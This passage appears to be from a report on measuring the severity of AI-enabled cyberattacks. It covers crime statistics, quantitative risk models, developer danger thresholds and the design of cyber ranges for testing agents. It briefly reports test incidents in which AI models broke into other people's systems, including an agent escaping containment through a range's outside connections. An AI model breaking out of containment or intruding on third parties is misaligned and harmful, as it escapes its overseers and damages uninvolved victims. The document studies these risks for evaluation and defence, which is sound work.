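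*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats the details of both disclosures as preliminary because organisations involved in the incidents wrote them. OpenAI's account has had some outside scrutiny. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately examined the models' behaviour. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also fairly points out that disclosures from two AI companies "do not establish an industry pattern". The disclosures show that such break-ins can happen, but not how often they would if attackers used the same models on purpose.

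### What national counts can and cannot reveal

National statistics avoid the problem of a few hand-picked cases. The FBI's complaint centre has counted online crime since long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so 2022 is almost entirely a year without it. The FBI's annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Losses from business email fraud | Losses from all online crime |
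|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 321,000 | $2.7 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | About 299,000 | $2.9 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | About 193,000 | $2.8 billion | $16.6 billion |

Phishing complaints fell by 40% in two years, while total losses rose by 61%. Neither figure separates out the crimes that involved AI, so the fall in complaints doesn't show that AI made no difference, and the rise in losses doesn't show that it caused a crisis. About half of the increase in losses came from investment fraud, in which criminals often talk to victims for weeks. AI could have helped with those conversations, but changes in cryptocurrency prices or in criminals' preferences could also have raised the losses.

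Business email fraud is a more revealing case. A criminal pretends to be a manager or supplier and asks a company such as Brandt Tiles to pay a false invoice. Fluent writing should help the criminal, yet losses hardly changed. This is evidence against a sudden, large effect of AI on this crime by 2024, but not against a small or later effect. The figures end before capable agents became widely available.

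Changes in reporting can also hide a trend:

Recorded attacks = actual attacks × share that someone records

Suppose there are 100,000 attacks and victims report 10% of them, or 10,000. If attacks rise to 125,000 but victims report only 8%, there are still 10,000 reports. The share reported could fall because people grow tired of reporting phishing, or because they don't recognize better-written messages as phishing.

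An unrelated event can also hide any effect of AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe a drop in phishing that followed the closure of a provider of free web addresses. A researcher who compared only the totals before and after ChatGPT could mistake that drop for a sign that AI had reduced phishing.

### Why a steady 1.4% is not entirely reassuring

The number of recorded software flaws rose much more suddenly. In November, Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

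This shows that AI is very good at finding flaws, but most of the people who report flaws are trying to get them repaired. The steady share confirms that the great majority of newly recorded flaws have not led to known attacks. However, a steady share of a growing total is a growing number:

Exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited

If the 1.4% applies to the whole total in both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws in 2026 and fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025. The number of exploited flaws could therefore have doubled along with the number recorded, even though the percentage stayed the same. If attackers had exploited no more flaws than before, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

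Even a doubling would not mean twice as much harm, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. Some of the increase could come from closer monitoring, while flaws recorded in November have had little time to attract attackers. The totals don't show whether attackers used AI to exploit the flaws or only read about flaws that defenders had found with AI.

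Sanabria wrote in September that he had not seen a rise in the use of previously unknown flaws. He argues that criminals don't need to look for new flaws because ones that are several years old still give them plenty of ways in. At Brandt Tiles, an update the contractor forgot two years ago may matter more than the thousands of flaws AI discovered this year.

### Two claims that went too far

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a language model to write parts of its own code while it ran. ESET found it on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET said it had not seen the program in real attacks and that it looked like a proof of concept, but many news reports treated it as a new criminal threat.

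PromptLock turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to VirusTotal during their own tests. ESET had correctly described what the program could do and was right to be cautious about real attacks. A file's presence on a public website doesn't establish that a criminal used it or that it had a victim. People mistook a laboratory prototype for a record of crime, and it provides no more evidence about severity than the university's experiment did.

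The second claim came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. It examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and linked about 80% of them to attackers who used AI. Beaumont and other specialists objected that the paper labelled nearly every major gang as an AI user without good evidence. MIT withdrew it that autumn.

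Even with better evidence about the gangs, the method could have produced a misleading figure. Suppose four gangs carry out 80 of 100 ransomware attacks, and each uses a chatbot in one attack to translate the ransom note. Counting by gang would classify 80% of the attacks as "AI-driven", although AI played a part in only four and may not have changed the outcome of any. The withdrawal shows that this paper could not measure how often ransomware gangs use AI, not that they rarely do.

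### Which attacks get into the records

An AI company can see only what happens on its own models. Google could say that criminals had probably not used Gemini for the login exploit, but could not identify the model they had used. If attackers split their work among several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. If a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company sees any of the work, and such gangs may become more common as these models improve.

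Investigators who start with evidence from the victim have to guess whether a person or a model was giving the commands. The Stack quotes the security firm Volexity, which concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. Volexity cited the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and its "nonsensical decisions", but warned that no single clue was conclusive. Because this method relies partly on spotting mistakes, it works best on attackers who use AI badly.

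Records of AI-assisted attacks could make the attackers look less skilled than they are, because investigators may recognise AI more often in clumsy attacks. For example, suppose AI helps with 100 attacks, 20 of them clumsy and 80 skilled. If investigators recognise AI in half of the clumsy attacks but in only one in 40 of the skilled ones, the records will contain ten clumsy attacks and two skilled ones. Clumsy attacks would then make up 83% of the known cases but only 20% of all the attacks, and a reader would wrongly conclude that attackers who use AI are mostly incompetent. Spies add to the problem because they try to keep victims from discovering the theft.

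Commercial interests, however, usually favour publishing alarming cases. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the November threat report and promotes Google's security product on the same page. Anthropic's account of the spying campaign ends by recommending that defenders use AI, which Anthropic sells. These companies may be right about the danger, but they have less reason to publish a failed attack that was quickly abandoned.

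The disclosures about the 2026 test incidents are more credible in this respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic were admitting that their own models had broken into other people's systems. But both companies still had an interest in how readers understood the events. Anthropic, for example, describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Readers can give more weight to the admissions that the break-ins happened than to the companies' explanations of the causes.

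## From a test score to an estimate of severity

Tests measure what a model can do, and records of attacks cover only the cases that someone noticed. Some researchers therefore try to calculate severity from a test result by estimating how many attackers will use the model, how often those attackers will succeed and how much their victims will lose. The methods range from a short checklist to simulations with thousands of estimated inputs.

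### A checklist for risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda borrow three steps from conventional risk assessment. An analyst names the hazard (one particular way of misusing a model), then estimates its frequency (how often attackers will misuse the model that way) and its consequence (how much harm they will do). A benchmark covers the hazard but not the consequence. It covers part of the frequency, because attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works reliably.

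Attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill, or helps them avoid detection. How much harm attackers do depends on who they are and what they want, whether the tool makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets people who previously could not carry out attacks do so.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the checklist to attackers who use an ordinary chatbot as an assistant. They asked three models 100 technical questions, five times each. They wrote two versions of each question, one worded neutrally, as a system administrator might ask it, and one that revealed the criminal purpose.

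| Model | Answered the neutral question | Answered it correctly | Answered when the purpose was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% | 81% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, although the models refused few neutral questions and two of them were correct about half the time. The chatbots helped attackers work somewhat faster with known techniques, but did not make attacks much cheaper or guide a complete novice through one.

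These models are now old, and the conclusion applies only to chatbots that answer questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automating the work after a break-in would be more worrying because it would save attackers a lot of labour. Agents can now do much of that work. Without its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra would meet at least three of the four adoption factors. It can cross a simulated company network without human guidance for about $429, and an attacker could run many copies at once.

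The checklist doesn't weight its seven factors, so two analysts could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the risk is moderate or high. No later event would clearly prove either analyst wrong.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss an objection to the whole approach. The objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, because a change in technology can suddenly make an impractical attack practical, so researchers should test as many capabilities as possible to get early warning. They accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers can't build defences against everything and must choose. They point to research on tiny changes to images that fool image-recognition software. More than 7,700 publications on the subject cite one early paper, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the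 mathematical methods in this research to cause harm.

Their reply is a good reason to assess risk before building defences, but a weaker reason to test less. OpenAI's early tests of GPT-6 Astra gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards, even though nobody could have known how many criminals would use the model.

### Where AI would save attackers money

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, focuses on the effort an attack takes. The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware, attacks that overload a service, and attacks on unknown flaws. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most effort and where cheap AI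 would therefore help most.

To check their choice of bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the Equifax breach, without AI. The experts had to assume that a Google security specialist of average skill was doing the work. The researchers counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

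| Stage | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Researching the target | 19% |
| Building the malicious program or exploit | 36% |
| Delivering it | 8% |
| Exploiting the weakness | 10% |
| Installing software on the victim's machine | 3% |
| Controlling that machine remotely | 6% |
| Carrying out the objective | 18% |

A simple formula gives the most an attacker can save at one stage:

Share of total cost saved = stage's share of the cost × reduction in the cost of that stage

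If writing messages makes up 5% of the cost of a gang's fraud operation, an AI that writes them for free saves at most 5%, so the gang could run only about 5% more operations on the same budget. But if AI halves the cost of a stage that makes up 36% of the total, the gang saves 18% and can run about 22% more operations.

An agent that can carry out a whole attack is more worrying than a tool that helps with one stage, because it could reduce costs throughout the attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that the AI company Magic treats a tenfold fall in the cost of certain serious attacks as a danger sign. A fall that large requires savings at nearly every stage. Even if AI made the three most expensive stages in the table free, more than a quarter of the cost would remain, so the total would fall less than fourfold.

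However, AI changes more than cost. The messages it writes for free may also be better, which would raise the fraud's success rate. And a person who cannot write an exploit doesn't attack at all, rather than spending 36% of a budget on writing one. If AI removes that obstacle, it adds a new attacker, whom the savings formula leaves out completely.

The cost shares also come from unusual attacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues chose for their exceptional impact. Leaving out one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, reduces the average share for the final stage from 18% to 11%. A criminal attacking Brandt Tiles would probably use an existing tool and spend almost nothing on development.

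Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private challenges that tested skills at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of the tasks on hiding an attack, 30% on developing malware and only 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. The scores are far out of date, and leading models have since become good at exploiting flaws.

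Even a current score would not directly measure how much money an attacker saves. Suppose a malware developer's tasks are equally long and a model completes 30% of them, but the developer has to check its answer to every task. If checking an answer takes a tenth as long as doing the task, the saving is 20%. If it takes three-tenths as long, there is no saving.

### Multiplying the whole chain

A fuller calculation includes everything from the number of attackers to the victims' losses:

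Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The table applies this formula to ransomware attacks on small companies in an imaginary country. All the figures are invented. The three columns with AI differ only in how many attacks each gang attempts.

| | Without AI | With AI, few attempts | With AI, middle estimate | With AI, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
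| Gangs | 200 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 500 | 600 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $300 million | $675 million | $1.1 billion | $5.6 billion |

The loss with AI could be from about twice to 19 times the loss without it, depending on one number that no benchmark measures. A better test could improve the estimate of the chance of success, but the highest estimate of the loss with AI would still be more than eight times the lowest. If all four inputs were twice their true values, the final estimate would be 16 times the true value.

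The inputs may also affect one another. A gang that makes 5,000 attempts probably chooses its targets less carefully than one that makes 600. If its chance of success fell to 1%, the highest estimate would drop from $5.6 billion to $1.9 billion. Companies might also improve their defences after the first wave of attacks.

Suppose the imaginary country has a million small companies. The middle estimate implies 7,500 successful attacks a year, so the average company has a 0.75% chance of suffering one and an expected loss of $1,125. Without AI, the expected loss would be $300. Nobody watches Brandt Tiles's network for most of the week, so its owner should probably assume a higher figure than the average.

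The calculation can still help the owner make a decision. If a tested backup kept off the network would reduce the loss from an attack by 80%, it would reduce the expected loss by 80% in every column. The owner can see that the backup is worth a lot without knowing how many attacks the gangs will attempt, though its exact value in dollars depends on that number.

### Networks of probabilities

A Bayesian network is a more flexible way to combine uncertain quantities. It is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain and has a table of probabilities, and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* includes a sketch of such a network for phishing, which connects factors such as the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

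A small version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 20% of malicious emails get past the filter at Brandt Tiles. Employees open 30% of the convincing ones that arrive and 10% of the clumsy ones. Without AI, 30% of the emails are convincing. With AI, 70% are. The chance that an employee opens a malicious email is then:

Without AI: 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 3.2%

With AI: 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 4.8%

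AI therefore increases the risk by half. But if a better filter let through only 10% of the emails, the chance with AI would fall to 2.4%, which is lower than it was without AI. We can also use the network to infer a cause from its effect. If an employee has opened a malicious email written with AI, there is an 88% chance that the email was convincing.

Unlike a fixed checklist, the network lets an analyst add an arrow if convincing emails also get past the filter more often, or change one table when new evidence arrives. But it will calculate a precise answer even when its probabilities are poor guesses. The Berkeley researchers who propose the method acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into these probabilities. They also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for the companies' products.

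### SaferAI's nine models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) have gone furthest in estimating the four quantities in the chain above. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they used these quantities to model nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Murray, Quarks and several of the others work for the research organisation SaferAI.

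The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers without useful AI, mostly from past incidents and industry reports. They then asked experts how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark. The experts repeated this for harder and harder tasks. A computer then drew a random value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values together. It did this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

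The models split the chance of success into tactics from MITRE's catalogue, such as initial access and lateral movement. An attacker has to succeed at all of the included tactics, so the model multiplies their probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each probability assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the previous tactic, so small disagreements can compound into large ones. If one expert gives each of ten tactics an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has an 11% chance. Another expert who gives each tactic 85% gets 20% for the whole attack.

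Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the values for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies, which is the closest to Brandt Tiles. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their numbers. This takes weeks or months, because a single model can require 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

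The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models, most of all in amateur phishing. But the totals are very sensitive to the estimates behind them. For the ransomware model, the researchers had estimates from both Claude and human experts. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

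In two models, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Claude had reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from how Claude expressed uncertainty. The original estimates, for attacks without AI, allowed for a few extremely large values, and Claude often replaced these estimates with narrower, more even ranges.

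In an invented example of this effect, nine attacks in ten cost the victim $100,000 and the tenth costs $5 million, so the average is $590,000. If someone then estimates that attacks with AI will cost between $100,000 and $200,000, the average falls to about $150,000. AI appears to have cut average losses by about three-quarters, even though the typical attack has become more expensive.

The phishing model relies on the two benchmarks, but neither tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, and they do not model how defenders would respond. They recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. This use seems reasonable, since the comparison with Claude showed that most of the disagreement was about quantities rather than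 probabilities.

A similar model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows that a large total can be based on little evidence. It divides an assumed $500 billion of yearly losses from cybercrime among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies account for $55 billion, the product of 500,000 attacks, a 20% success rate and a loss of $550,000 each. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the method, and warn against using them to decide whether to release a model. The $55 billion is more than three times the total losses from online crime reported to the FBI in 2024. The FBI's figure is incomplete, so the gap does not prove the estimate wrong, but it shows why such a model needs data from insurers and surveys of victims.

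### How developers set danger levels

AI developers cannot wait for these estimates to improve before they decide whether a model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes several kinds of threshold that can trigger further tests or safeguards. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood or size of the harm. These matter most but are hard to estimate, so most developers use capability thresholds instead. Capability thresholds usually concern a model's ability to give people with little expertise a lot of help with a sophisticated attack, or to carry out a whole attack without human help.

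OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

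In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive OpenAI's Critical rating, which requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" leaves out the number of attackers, how often they attack and what their victims lose, so it does not measure severity. In the invented ransomware example, a model reaching this level would mainly provide evidence about the 3% chance of success. A model could reach this level and cause little harm because its safeguards work, while a weaker model that anyone can download might cause much more. The threshold is still useful as a precaution, because OpenAI can use it to decide when to add safeguards even though nobody can yet estimate the losses they would prevent.

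Estimates of severity depend heavily on what counts as a well-protected target. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target in Irregular's simulated network attacks. The results are compatible because the targets and the kinds of help were different. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement about which security practices count as the best available.

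Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" also leave a lot of room for judgement. In 2023, a draft of OpenAI's framework suggested a numerical threshold instead. A model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people working on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says the reason is unknown. A number is easier to check than an adjective, but a small trial could easily put a model on the wrong side of a strict limit, for example by measuring an improvement of 1.9 times when the true effect is 2.1. The Berkeley researchers therefore want thresholds to include the probability that a model has crossed them.

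They also criticise developers for comparing each new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. If ten successive models each increase the expected harm by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the harm by about 2.6.

### How well the experts predict

The quantitative models rely on expert estimates because, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains, no cybersecurity benchmark connects its scores to specific threats. The paper points out that the American nuclear regulator successfully uses expert estimates to assess power plants. But engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail, and these parts do not adapt to better defences the way attackers do.

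At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants worried that few experts know enough about both AI and the relevant danger. Some wanted to find out whether language models could replace human experts, but others objected that there is little evidence this works. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests the idea partly by comparing panels of language models with human panels, including those from SaferAI's research. Agreement would show that a model can imitate the experts more cheaply, but the experts could still be wrong.

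Murray and colleagues checked their experts' estimates for consistency, but these checks did not compare the estimates with what actually happened. One expert estimated that a quantity would be three times lower with AI than the starting value without it, perhaps because they overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult. The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who are aware of their own uncertainty might. Some did, but others hardly did.

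If an expert is 80% sure of each range they give, about eight in ten of those ranges should contain the true value. Nobody can check this for most of the inputs in these models, even years later, because gangs do not publish how many attacks they attempt and victims often don't notice failed ones.

The few predictions we can check were wrong in different directions. In a 2022 model of AI's effects on phishing, described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, AI matched human experts, with a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. Two years later, AI-written emails reached 54% in the small trial by Heiding and colleagues, though only 10% in the later German one. AISI expected its hardest network to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. These predictions underestimated what AI could do, but people who expected a large wave of AI-written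 phishing soon after ChatGPT's release overestimated how quickly criminals would use it.

Errors like these can cancel out in a total. Suppose experts estimate that each gang will make 3,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success, but each gang actually makes 1,000 attempts with a 3% chance. Both give 30 successful attacks per gang, so the estimated loss looks correct. If each gang then adopts the new tools more widely and makes 3,000 attempts, it will succeed 90 times, three times what the experts predicted for that many attempts.

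## What a more realistic evaluation requires

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that Britain's AISI moved from capture-the-flag challenges to whole networks because the challenges left out too much of a real attack. AISI had started with the challenges because it often has only a short time with a new model before release and needed tests that a computer could mark, which is easy when the answer is a hidden string. But the challenges usually ran on a few Linux servers that could all reach one another, so one quick scan showed an agent everything it could attack. They also had few false trails and almost never had good security monitoring.

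Challenge designers also leave out tedious work because human players would not enjoy it. Ghanem thinks this is some of the most useful work to measure. Searching thousands of files for one password takes a person days, so an agent that does it cheaply could save an attacker a lot of labour.

AISI built its own ranges from virtual machines, with firewalls between them and several operating systems, because it could not simply buy a suitable one. Ghanem found that most existing ranges were for training people or testing older kinds of AI. Some teams have a program assemble a range from ready-made parts, but then the parts rarely fit together as they do in a real company, where a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network works.

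Ghanem also said he would probably want to check the ability to avoid detection first. Fourteen months later, the ranges AISI described still had no defensive tools, and even Zero Energy has nobody to respond to its alarms.

### Unplanned routes and ordinary users

Zero Energy is the best example of a range without a planted route, but nobody knows how many routes such a range contains. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 18 sets of test systems and found this problem in GOAD, a practice network of Windows servers with dozens of possible attack paths and no complete list of them. Testers therefore can't say what share of the paths an agent found, which was also true of the real flaws in DARPA's contest.

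Testing a model on a machine with several weaknesses can also fail to show which ones it can't exploit. Happe and colleagues found that models attacking one practice machine always took the same easy path, so the researchers built a separate machine for each type of weakness. Separate machines are better for measuring skills, but the original machine was arguably closer to Brandt Tiles, where an intruder needs only the easiest way in.

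Sixteen of the 18 sets in the review test attacks on single machines, and most test networks have no users. Happe and Cito point out that users and scheduled jobs can be part of an attack. When an administrator logs in to a Windows machine that an intruder controls, the intruder may be able to steal the login data and reuse it elsewhere. This method can't work in a test network where nobody logs in, so the agent may look weaker than it is.

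Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tries to fill this gap. Irregular takes real incidents, works out what the attackers had to decide at each point, and builds new networks that present similar choices. The networks contain simulated employees, some more careful than others, whom the model can try to deceive. In some scenarios the model has to extract a password from a recording of a simulated meeting. Monitoring tools respond to what the model does. Irregular tests single skills, sequences of steps and whole campaigns, so it can see whether a model that does well on separate tasks fails when it has to combine them.

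These are improvements, but how realistic the simulated employees are depends on the designers' assumptions. Irregular says they reflect behaviour observed in security research, but it reports no comparison with real staff. In the trials described earlier, between 10% and 54% of people clicked on personalised AI emails, so a designer could defend very different levels of gullibility. Nobody seems to have shown that a range's simulated users behave like the employees of a real company.

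Irregular acknowledges that its environments remain artificial, that it measures the build-up of errors only coarsely, and that it does not yet fully cover teams of agents. The last gap matters more now that Google has reported attackers moving towards such teams. Irregular also has a commercial interest in arguing for harder tests, because it supplies tests to AI developers. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that use them. The paper also reports that no model had yet solved any of Irregular's new scenarios, which shows that the scenarios were hard but not that they were realistic.

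### Detection that has consequences

All 18 sets that Happe and Cito reviewed consist of fixed challenges with nobody defending them. The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which AI defenders could lock the attacker out, are a working example of the alternative. I­n a cheaper version, testers install ordinary monitoring software, let the agent finish, and record when the first alarm went off and when the theft happened. They can then work out what a response would have prevented:

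Adjusted success rate = runs in which the theft came before the response / all runs

The same runs can give a separate estimate for each kind of company. Suppose an agent steals the customer list in all ten of its runs. The theft comes less than an hour after the first alarm in two runs, between one and eight hours after in three, and between eight hours and two days after in five. A company that takes an hour to shut intruders out would lose the list in two of the ten runs, and one that takes eight hours would lose it in five. Brandt Tiles would lose it in all ten if the contractor had just left for three days.

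This method assumes that the defenders' response always works and that the agent would have behaved the same way with someone watching. An agent that loses its access might try another route, and one that is being watched might move more slowly from the start. A few runs with live defenders would show how far off the adjusted figures are.

### Breaking in and moving around

Evaluators should state when a test starts inside the network, and they should test separately how an attacker gets in. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had access, because there are many ways to get it and AISI wanted to know what a model could do next. Professional penetration testers often start inside for the same reason. Booz Allen's index covers both starting points by testing intrusions with and without a stolen login.

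The two results are hard to combine unless the second test starts where the first one ended. At Brandt Tiles, the second test would start on the web server with the website account's limited permissions, rather than on an office computer with an employee's password.

### Baselines, budgets and fresh tasks

A score means more if readers know how a person or an ordinary tool would do on the same task. Many of the papers Happe and Cito reviewed compared a new AI agent only with an older one, which does not show whether either adds anything to the software attackers already have. Comparisons with ordinary software can also be unfair. ZAP, a free program that searches websites for flaws, has an automatic mode that stops after one minute by default, so an agent that runs for hours should beat it.

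Human baselines cost more, but results from people without AI stay useful for longer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies by the research organisation RAND. In the first, people with access to AI tools did not do significantly better than people without them, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. If nearly everyone fails a task, a modest benefit from AI cannot show up in the results. In the second study, RAND compared people with AI agents as of April 2026 and concluded that agents had made attack skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A company that relied on the first study alone would have been reassured by results from tools that were already out of date.

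Unreported budgets are easier to fix, because testers just have to state the limit on each attempt. Only half of the papers in Happe and Cito's review gave this limit, which ranged from 15 to 60 commands, or from ten minutes to 48 hours. An agent allowed 15 commands could not finish the 32 steps of The Last Ones, however capable it was.

Fresh tasks are harder to supply. Irregular keeps its scenarios private. Happe and Cito suggest that testers who publish theirs should generate new usernames, passwords and file locations for each run, so that a model cannot repeat an answer from memory. New details don't help if the model remembers the method. Happe and Cito also recommend canaries, unique strings that help reveal whether a developer has trained a model on the test. Using only recent flaws excludes the old software and techniques that still matter in many companies.

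### Measuring the damage

Ghanem wanted ranges to check whether an attack had its intended effect, such as getting data out of the network or changing what industrial equipment does. CVE-Bench and SCONE-bench already do this for web applications and cryptocurrency.

No test described so far measures how long an attack would stop Brandt Tiles from taking orders, which is the loss that would worry its owner most. A research team could measure part of that loss by giving the copied network a backup system and a stream of simulated orders, letting the agent attack, and then asking an administrator to restore everything. The result would be in hours of lost business, and would leave out customers who never came back and any ransom the owner paid.

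### What realism costs

Realistic ranges take a lot of work to build and may not stay useful for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and both Astra models solved it in every completed run that AISI reported. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

Repeating a long attack is also expensive. Suppose a team wants to know whether defenders reduce an agent's success rate from 50% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 93 runs with defenders and 93 without. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours. At those rates, the 186 runs would cost about $31,000 and take almost four months on one copy of the network, or less on several copies at once. Most papers in Happe and Cito's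 review reported between one and six attempts per model.

Live networks don't have to be built, but a tester can't restore 8,000 machines to their original state after each attempt, and the law limits whom the agent may attack. Real exploits are also unpredictable. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that often fails and sometimes crashes the target. A crash in a range delays the test by a few minutes, but a crash in a hospital could do much more harm.

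Containment becomes harder as a range becomes more realistic. A real company network exchanges email with outsiders and downloads software, but the agent could escape through any of these connections, as OpenAI found in July. For attacks on the core of an operating system, Happe and Cito recommend complete virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share that core with the computer they run on. A tester can also simulate the outside world, which is safer but less realistic.

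Publishing the details of a cyber range lets other researchers check it, but it also lets attackers learn from it and developers train on it, even by accident. Keeping the details private prevents this, but then outsiders have to trust the tester. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the conditions of the test, such as the defences and the budget, and give the full network only to a few independent reviewers. Testers could publish everything once models solve the range reliably, because it then has little value as a test.

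### One realistic test or several cheaper ones

A team with a fixed budget might do better with several cheap tests. They show more clearly which skill an agent lacks, and the team can run them as new models come out.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon tested its model's knowledge with public question sets and its practical skill with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, along with studies involving human experts. The two automated tests took very little computation because the model had to solve each item in a single response. But a real attacker can run a command, see it fail and try again. The challenge score therefore probably understated what the same model could do as an agent, and the expert studies had to make up for this.

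MITRE's *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader framework, in which security experts design tests around what real attackers do, and tries it out with three very different benchmarks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about attack methods, more than 90% of which DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly. In another, models act as attackers in CyberLayer, a detailed simulation of attack and defence. OCCULT's main contribution is to connect results to the methods of known attackers, so that even a failure provides information about part of an attack. But its benchmarks have the usual limits of question sets and simulations, and the models in its first tests are long out of date.

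Several tests are better than one only if their errors differ. Suppose ten tests each miss the true success rate by about 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average will typically be off by about six points (20 / √10). If all ten are 20 points too high because none has a defender, the average is also 20 points too high, and adding a hundred more capture-the-flag challenges would not reduce that error.

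The best plan is probably to run cheap tests on every new model and add tests on a realistic cyber range when scores on the cheap tests rise sharply. Researchers also need to run some attacks with and without defenders or users to learn how much leaving out each one changes the result, and they would have to repeat these comparisons for new models.

### Checking predictions against real attacks

A test could include defenders, users and a backup system and still predict real harm badly. To find out how well it predicts harm, testers would have to write down what a score implies for real attacks before they happen, then compare that prediction with the results. No team appears to have done this yet for a cyber benchmark.

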